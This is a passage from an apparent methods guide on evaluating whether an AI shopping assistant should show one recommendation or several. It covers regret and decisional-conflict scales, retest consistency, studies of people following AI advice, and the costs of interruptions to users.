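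The bias would also favour showing options. Suppose 20 people in every 100 would overvalue a brighter screen if they saw two screens side by side. In the group shown three laptops, these 20 buy the one with the brighter screen and keep it after reading the full list, so they count as accurate. In the single-answer group, they buy the recommended laptop with the dimmer screen, read the list, and switch, so they count as inaccurate. Accuracy is 20 points higher with options, although the only lasting effect on those 20 people is that they paid more. FlatFinder is less exposed to this problem because both versions showed six flats at once. But nobody checked on the students after they moved in, so the "best" flat there is still only the one judged best from a list.

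Randomising how participants review the laptops is a simple way to check whether side-by-side comparison produces the result. Half the participants in each arm compare the laptops side by side. The other half see a few of them one at a time, on different days if possible, and rate each one without going back. These few should include the laptop they chose and the ones that rank highest for them. If showing options improves choices by about the same amount under both kinds of review, side-by-side comparison isn't producing the result. If the benefit disappears when people see one laptop at a time, showing options may mainly make people care about differences they will soon forget.

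Measuring what happens after people start using the laptop gives a fuller answer. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the experimenter can compare the average experience of everyone assigned to see three laptops with that of everyone assigned to see one, without knowing which laptop would have been best for each person. Concrete questions work better than a general rating. The experimenter can ask how many days the user carried the laptop last week, how often they left it at home because it was heavy, and whether the battery ran out while they were with a client.

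Asking buyers about their experience with a product requires real purchases and weeks of waiting, and it can still miss important differences. A buyer can't tell from the first month of use that one battery will last two years longer than another. For a feature like that, a side-by-side comparison before buying may be a better guide to what will matter than a buyer's report from using a single machine.

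## Measuring satisfaction and regret

How people feel about the laptop they chose may not match how well it suits them, so an experimenter has to measure the two separately. The usual question is "How satisfied are you?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who answers 4 may be thinking of the assistant's friendly tone, how quickly they finished, or the laptop itself. Showing three laptops could improve one of these and worsen another, so each needs its own questions.

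| What the questions are about | Sample items |
|---|---|
| The assistant | "The assistant was pleasant to deal with." "I would use it again." |
| The process | "Choosing a laptop was stressful." "It took more effort than it was worth." |
| The result | "I am satisfied with the laptop I chose." "It suits the way I work." |
| Wishing one had chosen otherwise (felt regret) | "I wish I had bought a different laptop." "I keep thinking about one I turned down." |

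An overall rating can hide opposite reactions. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared a robot with a smartphone for recommending films. People found the robot more enjoyable but also more irritating, and their overall satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly.

That review covers 23 studies of chatbots that recommend things, published between 2017 and 2025. The studies used 71 different measures of user experience. Eighteen studies measured satisfaction, and 21 relied at least partly on users' own reports, mostly from a single questionnaire after the session. The review does not list regret as a measure for any study.

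Such questionnaires can miss large changes in what people do. Ma and Ziegler compared a passive shopping chatbot with one that prompted people to compare products or check details. The prompts made the 184 participants much more likely to check details (by 1.45 standard deviations), but ratings of the experience did not differ significantly. An experimenter with only the ratings would have concluded that the prompts did almost nothing. However, checking details doesn't prove that anyone chose better.

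### The Decision Regret Scale

*Validation of a decision regret scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested a five-item questionnaire on four groups of patients who had made different medical decisions. People fill it in after deciding, preferably once they have experienced the result, and rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The table shows the score for an invented buyer of the 14-inch laptop, calculated using the method in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*.

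| Statement (the third is reworded) | Answer | After reversing items 2 and 4 | Subtract 1, multiply by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It was the right decision | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 2. I regret the choice that was made | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 3. Given another chance, I would choose the same way | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| 4. The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. The decision was a wise one | 2 | 2 | 25 |

Reversing an item means subtracting the answer from 6, so that a higher number always means more regret. The last column adds up to 125, and dividing by five gives a score of 25 out of 100.

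Published scoring instructions sometimes differ. The scoring line in PhenX Toolkit's *Data Collection Worksheet* leaves out the reversing and the averaging, and would give this buyer 275 on a scale that is supposed to end at 100. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* uses a scale from 0 to 20, on which the same answers score 5. Comparing regret scores across studies therefore requires checking how each study calculated them.

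Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 5 points. A 3-point difference in average score between two arms could therefore mean that six people in ten moved one answer by one step, or that one person in ten scored 30 points higher. The second is more worrying, so it helps to report the spread of scores as well as the average.

*People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports a survey of 1,373 people in Canada about difficult health decisions. Regret scores averaged 28.8 with a standard deviation of 19.6, so 3 points is about 0.15 standard deviations. Scores above 25 counted as an important level of regret. The invented buyer scores exactly 25, so one more step toward regret on one item would put them in that group.

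A difference of a few points in one person's regret score is not meaningful. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a test–retest reliability of 0.71. If the reliability were the same in the Canadian survey, the typical error in one person's score would be about 11 points.

The scale is also an imperfect fit for laptop purchases. Few buyers will say that a laptop did them a lot of harm, and if everyone scores 0 on the harm item, any difference on the other four items shrinks by a fifth in the total score. Experimenters can't drop or reword the item, because the terms on the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute (OHRI) *Decision Regret Scale* page allow them only to add the specific decision.

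### The Decisional Conflict Scale

The Decisional Conflict Scale measures how unsure people feel about a choice. O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) divides its 16 statements into five groups.

| Group | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know which options are available to me." |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
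| Uncertainty | 3 | "This decision is easy for me to make." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision." |

People can answer the decisional conflict scale while they are still deciding, but *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* explains that the four "effective decision" statements are only for those who have already decided. Each answer scores from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the total score is the average multiplied by 25.

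Suppose the same buyer agrees with the first nine statements (1 point each), neither agrees nor disagrees with the three on uncertainty (2 each), and agrees with the last four (1 each). The sum is 9 + 6 + 4 = 19, the average is 1.19, and the score is 29.7. According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to act on their decisions, while scores above 37.5 are associated with delay or doubt, so this buyer falls between the two groups.

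Changing the answer to one statement by one step moves the score on this scale by only about 1.6 points. O'Connor usually plans studies to detect a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, the standard deviation was 21.6 among 45 patients, so that difference would be roughly 6 to 9 points. A difference of 2 or 3 points is small by this standard.

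The total score is a poor measure of the effect of showing alternatives. People who see three laptops should be more likely to agree that they know which options are available, while people who see only one should be more likely to agree that the decision is easy. These effects could cancel out and leave the total unchanged, so the experimenter should report a separate score for each group of statements.

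### Why people may regret a better choice

People can regret a purchase only if they compare it with something. *Investor regret* describes them as imagining what could have happened instead and using that as the reference point. This is why, in the comparison at the start, the buyer who chose from three laptops could still regret the 16-inch screen despite getting the better laptop, while the buyer who saw a single recommendation regretted nothing.

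But people may regret a decision less when they can see the alternatives they passed up than when those stay unknown, according to findings reported by Sanchez (2022) in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*. Perhaps people imagine unknown alternatives as better than they are. In the experiments in *Opportunity Cost Neglect Attenuates the Effect of Choices on Preferences*, people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options ended up further apart when the rejected option was explicit at the time of choice. So buyers who saw all three laptops might be more content with the one they chose.

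Satisfaction also depends on details of presentation that have little to do with the product:

- Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, found that people were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, when they saw the options one at a time instead of all at once. An assistant that spreads three laptops over three messages may therefore get lower ratings than one that puts them in a table.
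- In a doctoral thesis, Gu found that covering the rejected options, or turning away from them, made people more satisfied with choices from large sets.
- Cho and Johar (2011), in *Attaining Satisfaction*, found that people who had done poorly on a task were as satisfied as better performers once reminded that they had met their own low goals. "This laptop meets everything you asked for" could work in the same way on a user who asked for very little, so the closing message should be the same in every arm.

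### The job seekers who earned more and felt worse

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) report the best-known case of people getting better results but feeling worse, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*. They recruited 548 students at 11 colleges in November of their final year and surveyed them again in February and May. At the start, the students answered 11 questions about whether they tend to look for the best option (maximisers) or settle for one that is good enough (satisficers).

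| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| "I wish I had pursued more options" (1 to 9) | 5.09 | 4.52 |
| Negative feelings in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximisers earned 20% more but were less satisfied, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups were fairly happy with their jobs. The salary and satisfaction analyses included fewer than a quarter of the 548 students, and these students rated jobs they had not yet started. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that salary is only one measure of a good job, and that maximisers may have been less satisfied because their working conditions were worse.

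The study does not establish that looking at many options made the maximisers unhappy, because it did not randomly assign students to search more. Maximisers already had more negative feelings than other students in November, when they were just beginning to look, and the gap was no larger in May. Iyengar and colleagues reply that students who fantasised about other jobs or wished they had pursued more options were less satisfied, even after accounting for how they felt at the start. However, students reported that wish in the same survey as their satisfaction, so disappointment with the job could have caused the wish.

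Other researchers question whether the scale identifies people who seek the best. Some of its items, such as having a hard time finding clothes one really loves, seem to measure difficulty choosing. Highhouse, Diab and Gillespie (2008), in *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, built an alternative scale and found no link between its scores and life satisfaction. Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance*, then gave both scales to 237 full-time workers. Maximising correlated with job satisfaction at −0.16 on the original scale and +0.20 on the alternative. The original scale had almost no correlation with income (0.04), so the salary advantage didn't reappear in this quite different group.

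Schwartz, who helped create the original scale, later changed his view of what belongs in it. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed 11 published scales and concluded that maximising means aiming to choose the best and searching through alternatives to find it. They treat regret and difficulty in deciding as possible causes or results of maximising, not as part of it. They also cite a study in which maximisers were less satisfied than satisficers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied after reversible ones, at least in the short term. Choosing a laptop that can be returned might therefore produce a different result from choosing a job.

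Experiments give better evidence about cause. Ma and Roese (2014), in *The maximizing mindset*, put people in a mindset of seeking the best, which increased regret, dissatisfaction and the likelihood of returning a product. The effect occurred only when people learned that they hadn't got the best. If laptop buyers react the same way, those who saw a single recommendation may report little regret mainly because nobody told them what else was available.

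### Revealing the full list to half of each arm

An experimenter can test for this by showing the same full list to a random half of each arm before asking about regret. The four-arm study described earlier already has everyone review the full list, so the experimenter only needs to vary whether that review comes before or after the regret question.

1. Right after people choose, ask everyone about the assistant and the process.
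2. Randomly pick half of each arm to review all 40 laptops and then answer the regret questions. The others answer the regret questions first and then review the laptops.
3. Offer the chance to switch only after people have answered, and don't mention it beforehand. People who have already swapped a bad laptop for a good one may have little left to regret.

These invented results are average scores on the Decision Regret Scale, with 100 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 20.

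| | Regret questions first | Full list first |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 12 | 27 |
| Three distinct laptops | 18 | 20 |
| Difference due to options | +6 | −7 |

If researchers asked the regret questions only before showing the list, they would conclude that options increase regret. Seeing the list raises regret by 15 points among people who got a single recommendation and by only 2 among those who saw three laptops, so much of the first group's contentment came from not knowing what they had missed. If the list had raised regret equally in both groups, the options group would still have been 6 points higher. Not knowing about the alternatives couldn't then explain that gap, but having to turn down attractive laptops might.

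The change from +6 to −7 is 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 21. The design needs a large sample because the margin of error for such a change is twice the margin for the overall difference between the two arms.

Both columns are useful. The left one is closer to ordinary use, since most buyers never read a catalogue after paying. Their satisfaction is real even if they don't know what else was available, but it is weak evidence of whether the assistant recommended the right laptop. In the right column, the side-by-side list may make people regret differences they would never notice in use.

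### When to ask, and what to do if nearly everyone is happy

People can best judge the assistant and the process immediately, while they remember the conversation. They can't yet judge the laptop's keyboard or battery, so researchers should ask about the result and regret again after a few weeks of use. Returns are worth recording too, because they show dissatisfaction that people might be too polite to report.

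The reveal can affect answers to the later survey, since everyone has seen the full list by then. To measure how regret develops in people who haven't seen the list, the experimenter can randomly select some participants in each arm and postpone their review until after the last survey. Their decision accuracy won't be comparable with that of participants who reviewed the list on the first day, so the experimenter should specify in advance how to analyse their data.

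Ratings can also be so high that they leave little room for improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. In one study covered by Mahmud and colleagues, 50 people rated their satisfaction with a nutrition assistant at an average of 4.60 out of 5. If a single laptop recommendation scored that well, showing options could raise the score by at most 0.4 points, however much it helped, but could lower it by much more. The regret scale has the same problem at the low end if most buyers score close to zero.

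A small pilot will show whether this is happening. If it is, the experimenter can ask a more demanding question, such as "How close is this to the best laptop you could have bought for under $1,000?", answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The answer depends heavily on what people know about the other laptops, so this question should also come before the full list for half of each arm and after it for the other half.

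### Why "Which version do you prefer?" is a weak substitute

Researchers could more simply let people try both versions of the assistant and ask which they would rather use, but the answer would combine all four kinds of satisfaction. Someone may prefer the single recommendation because it was quicker, without knowing that it led them to a worse laptop. Having each person try both versions also brings back the problem of carry-over.

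People may not notice which version of the assistant helps them, as Schleef's lottery experiment suggested. A company still has reason to ask users what they think of each version, because those who dislike seeing three laptops may stop using the assistant. But it should treat their answers as ratings of the assistant, not as evidence about the purchase.

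## Checking whether the choice still holds weeks later

Someone who writes "under 1.3 kilograms" while looking at a 1.1-kilogram laptop may want a light machine for years or forget about weight within days. If the preference is really theirs, it should still guide their choices when the three laptops are no longer on the screen. A person who walks to clients' offices is reminded of the weight of their bag every day. A desk worker who wanted a light laptop only because two of the three were light has no such reminder, so the preference will probably fade.

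### The recontact procedure

1. On the first day, after the full-list review and the switching task, record which laptop each person ends up with and what they say matters to them. Tell them to expect another survey, but not that it will repeat the question.
2. Contact everyone in every arm again after the same interval, such as four weeks.
3. Before showing any laptops, ask people to write down what matters to them, without letting them see their earlier list. The laptops would remind them of weight.
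4. Show the same 40 laptops at the same prices in a new random order, without marking the earlier choice, and ask people to choose afresh.
5. Ask what has happened since the first day, such as a new job or a laptop purchase.
6. Show people their earlier choice, and ask those who changed it why they did.

Retest consistency is then

retest consistency = people who make the same choice both times ÷ people who choose both times.

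The first choice in this calculation should be the one people made after the full-list review, not the one they made with the assistant. Otherwise someone who got a single recommendation might switch because the list includes a better laptop, and the experimenter would be measuring decision accuracy again. If people see the same list both times, a change must have some other cause.

Consistency also depends on how precise the question is. In a retest reported in *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer about whether they would take a test, but only 14 of 42 said they would pay the same amount for it as before. Similarly, a buyer who switches from a 1.1-kilogram laptop to a 1.2-kilogram one probably still wants a light laptop. An experimenter who sets weight ranges in advance can report both how many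 people chose the same laptop and how many stayed within the same range.

### How often people contradict themselves anyway

People often make different choices when asked the same question twice, even when nothing has changed. So if 30% of the people who saw three laptops choose a different one four weeks later, that doesn't necessarily show that the options created short-lived preferences.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose one lottery from each of ten pairs. Each pair came up three times in one session, separated by other questions, and the students got no feedback on their winnings. In four of the pairs, neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one lottery paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal probability, and the other always paid between $1.60 and $2.80. Overall, 90% of the students changed their choice on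 at least one pair. Between 39% and 51% did so on each of the four hard pairs, compared with no more than 6% on each of the six easier ones.

These figures cover three choices, while a retest compares two. If someone picks one lottery twice and the other once, their answers differ in two of the three possible comparisons. On average, about 46% of students contradicted themselves on a hard pair, so two of their choices would differ about 30% of the time (two-thirds of 46%), which implies a retest consistency of about 70% within a single session. *Experience and rationality under risk* reports almost the same figure, 70.8%, for people repeating a choice between options they valued about equally.

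Forgetting can't explain all of this. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked some questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would, and 71% still contradicted themselves. Most of these students later said they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk. In a separate experiment with payoffs ten times as large, half of the 26 students still gave different answers to the same question. Outside gambling, 34% of another group were inconsistent when choosing between earlier and later payments.

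*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the finding and linked it to conflicts between features that stand out, rather than to the difficulty of the task. Choosing between a light laptop with a small screen and a heavy one with a big screen involves a similar conflict, so laptop buyers may be inconsistent for the same reason.

Participants may also hedge if the experimenter will draw one of their two choices at random to decide which laptop they could win. Holding a separate draw after each session, and announcing the first result before the second session starts, removes the incentive to hedge.

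Studies with longer intervals give some idea of how well choices hold after several weeks. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples, with real purchases, and repeat the choices two weeks later. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) asked 172 people in central Germany to choose between plans for wind power, and asked them again after eleven months. The paper also reviews earlier studies of choices about health and social care, two of which are in the table.

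| What people chose between | Options per question | Time between choices | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries with no obvious winner | 2 | Same session | About 70% |
| Treatments for knee injuries | 2 | Two weeks | 86% |
| Bags of apples | 3 | Two weeks | 79% |
| Social services for older people | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Plans for wind power | 3 | Eleven months | 59% |

Consistency was lowest after eleven months, but it was also fairly low within a single session when the choices were hard. The number of options matters too, because people who choose at random between two equally popular options will match their earlier choice half the time, but only a third of the time with three. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

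kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 0 if people agree with their earlier choices no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.62 for the apples and 0.38 for the wind power plans.

Unlike these figures, the comparison arm gives a reliable baseline for choosing among 40 laptops, because its members choose from the same list after the same interval and go through the same changes in prices, jobs and mood.

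### An example with 200 people in each arm

Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns 400 people to a single recommendation or three distinct laptops, and contacts them all again four weeks later.

| | Single recommendation | Three distinct laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Returned after four weeks | 180 | 170 |
| Chose the same laptop again | 108 | 119 |
| Retest consistency | 60% | 70% |

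Three in ten of the people who saw three laptops changed their choice, but so did four in ten of those who saw one. The difference in consistency is 10 points in favour of the options. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 180 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 170) ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 19.9 points. The true difference could be substantial or close to zero.

Drop-out makes the result even less certain. If all 30 people missing from the options arm would have changed their choice, and all 20 missing from the single-recommendation arm would have kept it, consistency would be 59.5% with options and 64% without. A less extreme assumption is that the missing people in both arms would have been as consistent as those who returned in the single-recommendation arm. Consistency would then be 68.5% with options and 60% without, so the advantage would fall only to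 8.5 points.

People who return can also differ from those who don't. In the wind power study, the survey company contacted 298 people to get 172 second interviews. Those who took part again were older than the others in the original survey, had higher incomes, and were more likely to be women. Liebe and colleagues found no sign that this biased their results when they considered the differences together, but a laptop study should make the same check in each arm.

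The raw percentages can also mislead if showing options leads most people to choose the same few laptops, because their first and later choices will then match more often by chance. Suppose chance alone would produce 10% agreement in the single-recommendation arm and 25% in the options arm. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.56 with a single recommendation and (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60 with options, so the gap between the arms shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.04.

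A more direct test of hidden preferences is to count the people who newly mention weight on the first day, mention it again four weeks later, and then choose the lighter of two unfamiliar laptops. Suppose 38 of the 200 people assigned to the options do all three, compared with 14 of the 200 assigned to a single recommendation. The difference is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5.5 to 18.5). This calculation includes everyone assigned to each arm and counts people who didn't return as not having kept the preference, which puts the options arm at a disadvantage here because more people dropped out of it.

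### Memory, commitment and habit

People may choose the same laptop again because they remember choosing it. Mørkbak and Olsen tried to check for this by asking people whether they had changed their answers, and 68% didn't know. Choices matched 90% of the time among those who said they hadn't changed any, and 83% among those who said they had, which suggests people remembered their answers poorly. But only two of the 25 people said they had changed their answers, so this is very weak evidence. The questionnaire also had 127 questions, and a dozen choices of apples are much harder to remember than one laptop you spent ten minutes choosing.

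Waiting longer gives people time to forget, but also time to change jobs or read reviews. Four weeks is a reasonable compromise for a laptop, though no study has established the best interval.

Some people will remember their choice and stick to it because they don't want to seem fickle. Others may have come to like the laptop slightly more because they chose it. Those who bought it may keep choosing it out of habit, because they are used to its keyboard and have never tried another.

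A choice in a new product category can help separate these explanations from a lasting preference. At the follow-up, the experimenter can ask people to choose a portable monitor from a list where lighter models cost more. Someone who dislikes carrying heavy things should tend to choose a light one, and remembering a particular laptop won't help them make that choice. If more people in the options arm choose a light monitor, they have probably learned something that applies beyond the original choice. They may only have learned to check the weight, though, so clearly marking the weight of every monitor makes the test fairer. If the arms don't differ, the result is harder to interpret, because people may carry a laptop every day but leave the monitor at home.

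The follow-up can check for commitment more directly by repeating the earlier $60 test, which offers people $60 to accept a heavier version of the laptop they chose. Someone who only wants to appear consistent has a reason to take the money, while someone who carries their laptop every day may well refuse it. People might also refuse because choosing the laptop made them like it more, so the monitor test is still useful.

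### When changing your mind is an improvement

A buyer who chose the lightest laptop may discover after a month that its fan is too loud for client meetings. If they now choose a slightly heavier, quieter one, their choice has changed because they know more about what they want.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this kind of learning in an online game with 646 players. Players spent a budget on fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only a rough guess of that value until they had bought the fruit. They could always buy bread instead, which was worth 65 points.

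Once players had made enough choices to contradict, they contradicted themselves less often as the game went on. Many early contradictions were a useful part of learning, since a player who tries a promising fruit and finds it is worth only 55 points should go back to bread.

But players could settle into consistent choices without having found everything they would like. In the 20-round version, 75% of players tried nothing new in the last five rounds, yet only 58% had tried every fruit worth more than bread by the end. On average, players' guesses about the fruits they hadn't tried were about 15 points too low. They tended to buy the fruits they overestimated, and so discover their mistake, but had little reason to try those they underestimated.

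The loss was small in this game, where players in the final round of the longer version earned about 95% of what they could have. The experimenters also assigned the values, so the game can't show whether real shoppers have fixed preferences to discover. It does show that people can be very consistent because they have stopped exploring. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), by the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that choices eventually settle down but not necessarily on what the person would like best.

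Seeing three distinct laptops might encourage people to try a friend's lightweight machine or visit a shop, and some would then change their minds. If fewer people stick with their first choice in the arm that saw alternatives than in the other arm, that could therefore be a benefit of the alternatives.

To learn why people changed their choices, the experimenter can have coders sort their reasons without knowing which arm each person was in. "The fan is too loud" suggests learning, "I no longer travel" suggests a change in circumstances, and "I don't know" could mean that the person was never sure. People can invent reasons for their choices, so asking them to choose a third time is a useful check. If changes between the first two choices were random, the third should match each of them about equally often. If people had learned something that still applied, the third should match the second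 more often.

Suppose 48 of the 51 people who changed laptops in the options arm return for a third session. If 30 repeat their second choice, 10 go back to their first, and 8 choose something else, most of the changes seem to have lasted. But some people may repeat their second choice because it is more recent and easier to remember, so the experimenter should again include an unfamiliar pair of laptops that differ in the feature that led to the change, such as fan noise.

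### Two trials that followed people who took advice from AI

Two recent trials followed people over time after they took advice from language models. A laptop study could borrow methods from both, although neither trial tested whether showing alternatives helps or asked people to repeat a choice.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 adults in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a hobby or a personal issue involving health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, so the 75.6% figure alone is not evidence of a very large influence.

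Well-being was slightly lower in the personal-advice group than in the hobby group right after the conversation, and about the same in both groups at the follow-up. So people's willingness to act on an assistant's advice doesn't show that it made them better off, just as keeping a laptop for a month doesn't show that it was the best one for them.

In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice reported that their well-being had improved more than those who hadn't. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to follow advice, and people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Comparing laptop buyers who kept their choice with those who changed it would have the same problem, since people who are generally content may also be less likely to switch.

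About 95% of participants returned for the second session, with no sign that drop-out differed between conditions. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second, and a laptop study could do the same. The trial relied on people's own reports, but a laptop study could ask buyers for a receipt.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a survey. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

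Over the five days, people came to see the model as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. These changes were about as large when the model had no information about the user, so they came from repeated use rather than personalisation. A study that followed only people with a personalised model could easily have attributed all of them to personalisation.

On the first day, people with either kind of personalised model were less willing to take its advice than those with the ordinary one. By the fifth day, that gap had closed by about half for the model with the survey profile. Someone who has always received single recommendations might similarly find being shown three laptops annoying at first but useful by the fourth purchase.

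The trial by Akbulut and colleagues ended on the fifth day, so it didn't measure which changes lasted after people stopped using the model. In a shopping study, researchers could have people use their assigned version for several purchases, then contact them a month after the last one and ask them to choose something without an assistant. If people who had seen options checked a suitcase's weight before buying it, and people who had received single recommendations did not, the first group would have learned something from the options that they could use on their own.

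## Measuring the cost of interruption and attention

Showing options takes a user's time and attention, even when it leads to a better choice. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a laptop, then starts writing a proposal for a client. Twenty minutes later, the assistant shows three options. The user compares them, picks one and returns to the proposal, but has forgotten what they meant to write next and later leaves a figure out of the budget.

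Reading time and the difficulty of returning to the proposal need separate measurements because they have different remedies. For example, shorter descriptions reduce reading time, while better timing makes it easier to return.

| Cost | Instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing | Logs of when options appear and when the user responds | The user may have left the desk |
| Resuming the task | Resumption lag: the time from closing the options to the next action on the proposal | People can start typing before they remember what they meant to say |
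| Added errors | Mistakes in the proposal, compared with those of an uninterrupted group | Serious mistakes are rare, so small studies miss them |
| Mental effort | The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire | People who ignored the options also report little effort |
| Dismissing prompts unread | The share of prompts closed within a second or two | A quick dismissal can be a sensible one |

An uninterrupted group also lets the experimenter check whether reading and resuming account for the whole delay. If they add up to 90 seconds but interrupted people finish four minutes later than uninterrupted ones, some of the delay is missing from the logs, perhaps because people were still thinking about laptops while they wrote. The experimenter needs these figures to calculate the break-even point at which options are worth showing, and needs them separately for each number of options because showing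 too many may cause choice overload.

### Reading time per message and in total

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs, each with a different version of a GPT-4 assistant. One version responded only when prompted. Another also sent messages or changed the code without being prompted. The third did the same and also showed a moving cursor and a note describing what it was doing. The researchers varied the order of the versions.

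| | Prompt only | Unasked help | Unasked help with cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Felt disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

Students took much less time to interpret each response when the assistant stepped in unasked, but they didn't finish significantly sooner. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average. Many unasked messages only acknowledged a finished block of code and offered more help. Short messages like these lower the average reading time per message without saving any work. Experimenters should therefore report total reading time per task as well as time per message.

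*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a field study, found a similar gap. Professional developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggestions in chats the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. The study measured the time until a developer accepted or copied a suggestion, so it left out time spent on suggestions they rejected. Developers may also have started chats mainly about their harder problems.

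### Getting back to the interrupted task

Resumption lag can be very short. *Souffleur* (2026) tested a glanceable display for spoken conversations with an AI by interrupting people for about a minute. They resumed after a median of 3.3 seconds with the display and 2.9 seconds with an ordinary chat screen, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference either way. In four conversations, the AI answered the person's first word as if it were a complete turn, so it took part in a recovery that the researchers had meant the person to make alone.

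By contrast, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research finding that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. These tasks are harder, but the researchers probably also measured something different. A writer can type the next word within three seconds and still need ten minutes to rebuild an argument. To measure the slower recovery, an experimenter can compare how much people write in the ten minutes after an interruption with how much the uninterrupted group writes at the same stage.

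The lag also includes the time the next step would have taken anyway. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested an eye-tracking aid in a simulation of drone control. After an interruption, people without the aid took a median of 4 seconds to make a simple decision and 11 seconds to make a complex one, but some of those 11 seconds were spent on the decision itself. Subtracting the usual pause before the same step in an uninterrupted group gives a fairer estimate of the delay caused by the interruption.

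### Finding errors that people rarely make

Students in the study by Pu and colleagues passed every test on 50 of the 54 programming tasks, so the pass rate was unlikely to show any harm from interruptions. A more sensitive method is to give everyone the same draft proposal with 20 planted mistakes and ask them to correct it. If uninterrupted people correct 17 on average and interrupted people correct 15, interruptions reduced the average by two corrections. The experimenter should also record finishing times, since some people will slow down to stay accurate.

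### The NASA Task Load Index

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed this questionnaire at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, used it. After finishing a task, people rate six aspects of it, usually from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| Subscale | What it asks | Single laptop | Three laptops |
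|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 30 | 45 |
| Physical demand | How much physical work it took | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 40 | 35 |
| Performance | How well it went (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 35 | 20 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 30 | 40 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the person felt | 25 | 20 |
| **Average** | | **27.5** | **27.5** |

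The averages are equal, but people comparing three laptops used more thought and effort and felt more successful and less frustrated. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the options made no difference. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites critics who warn that a single score can hide its components in this way.

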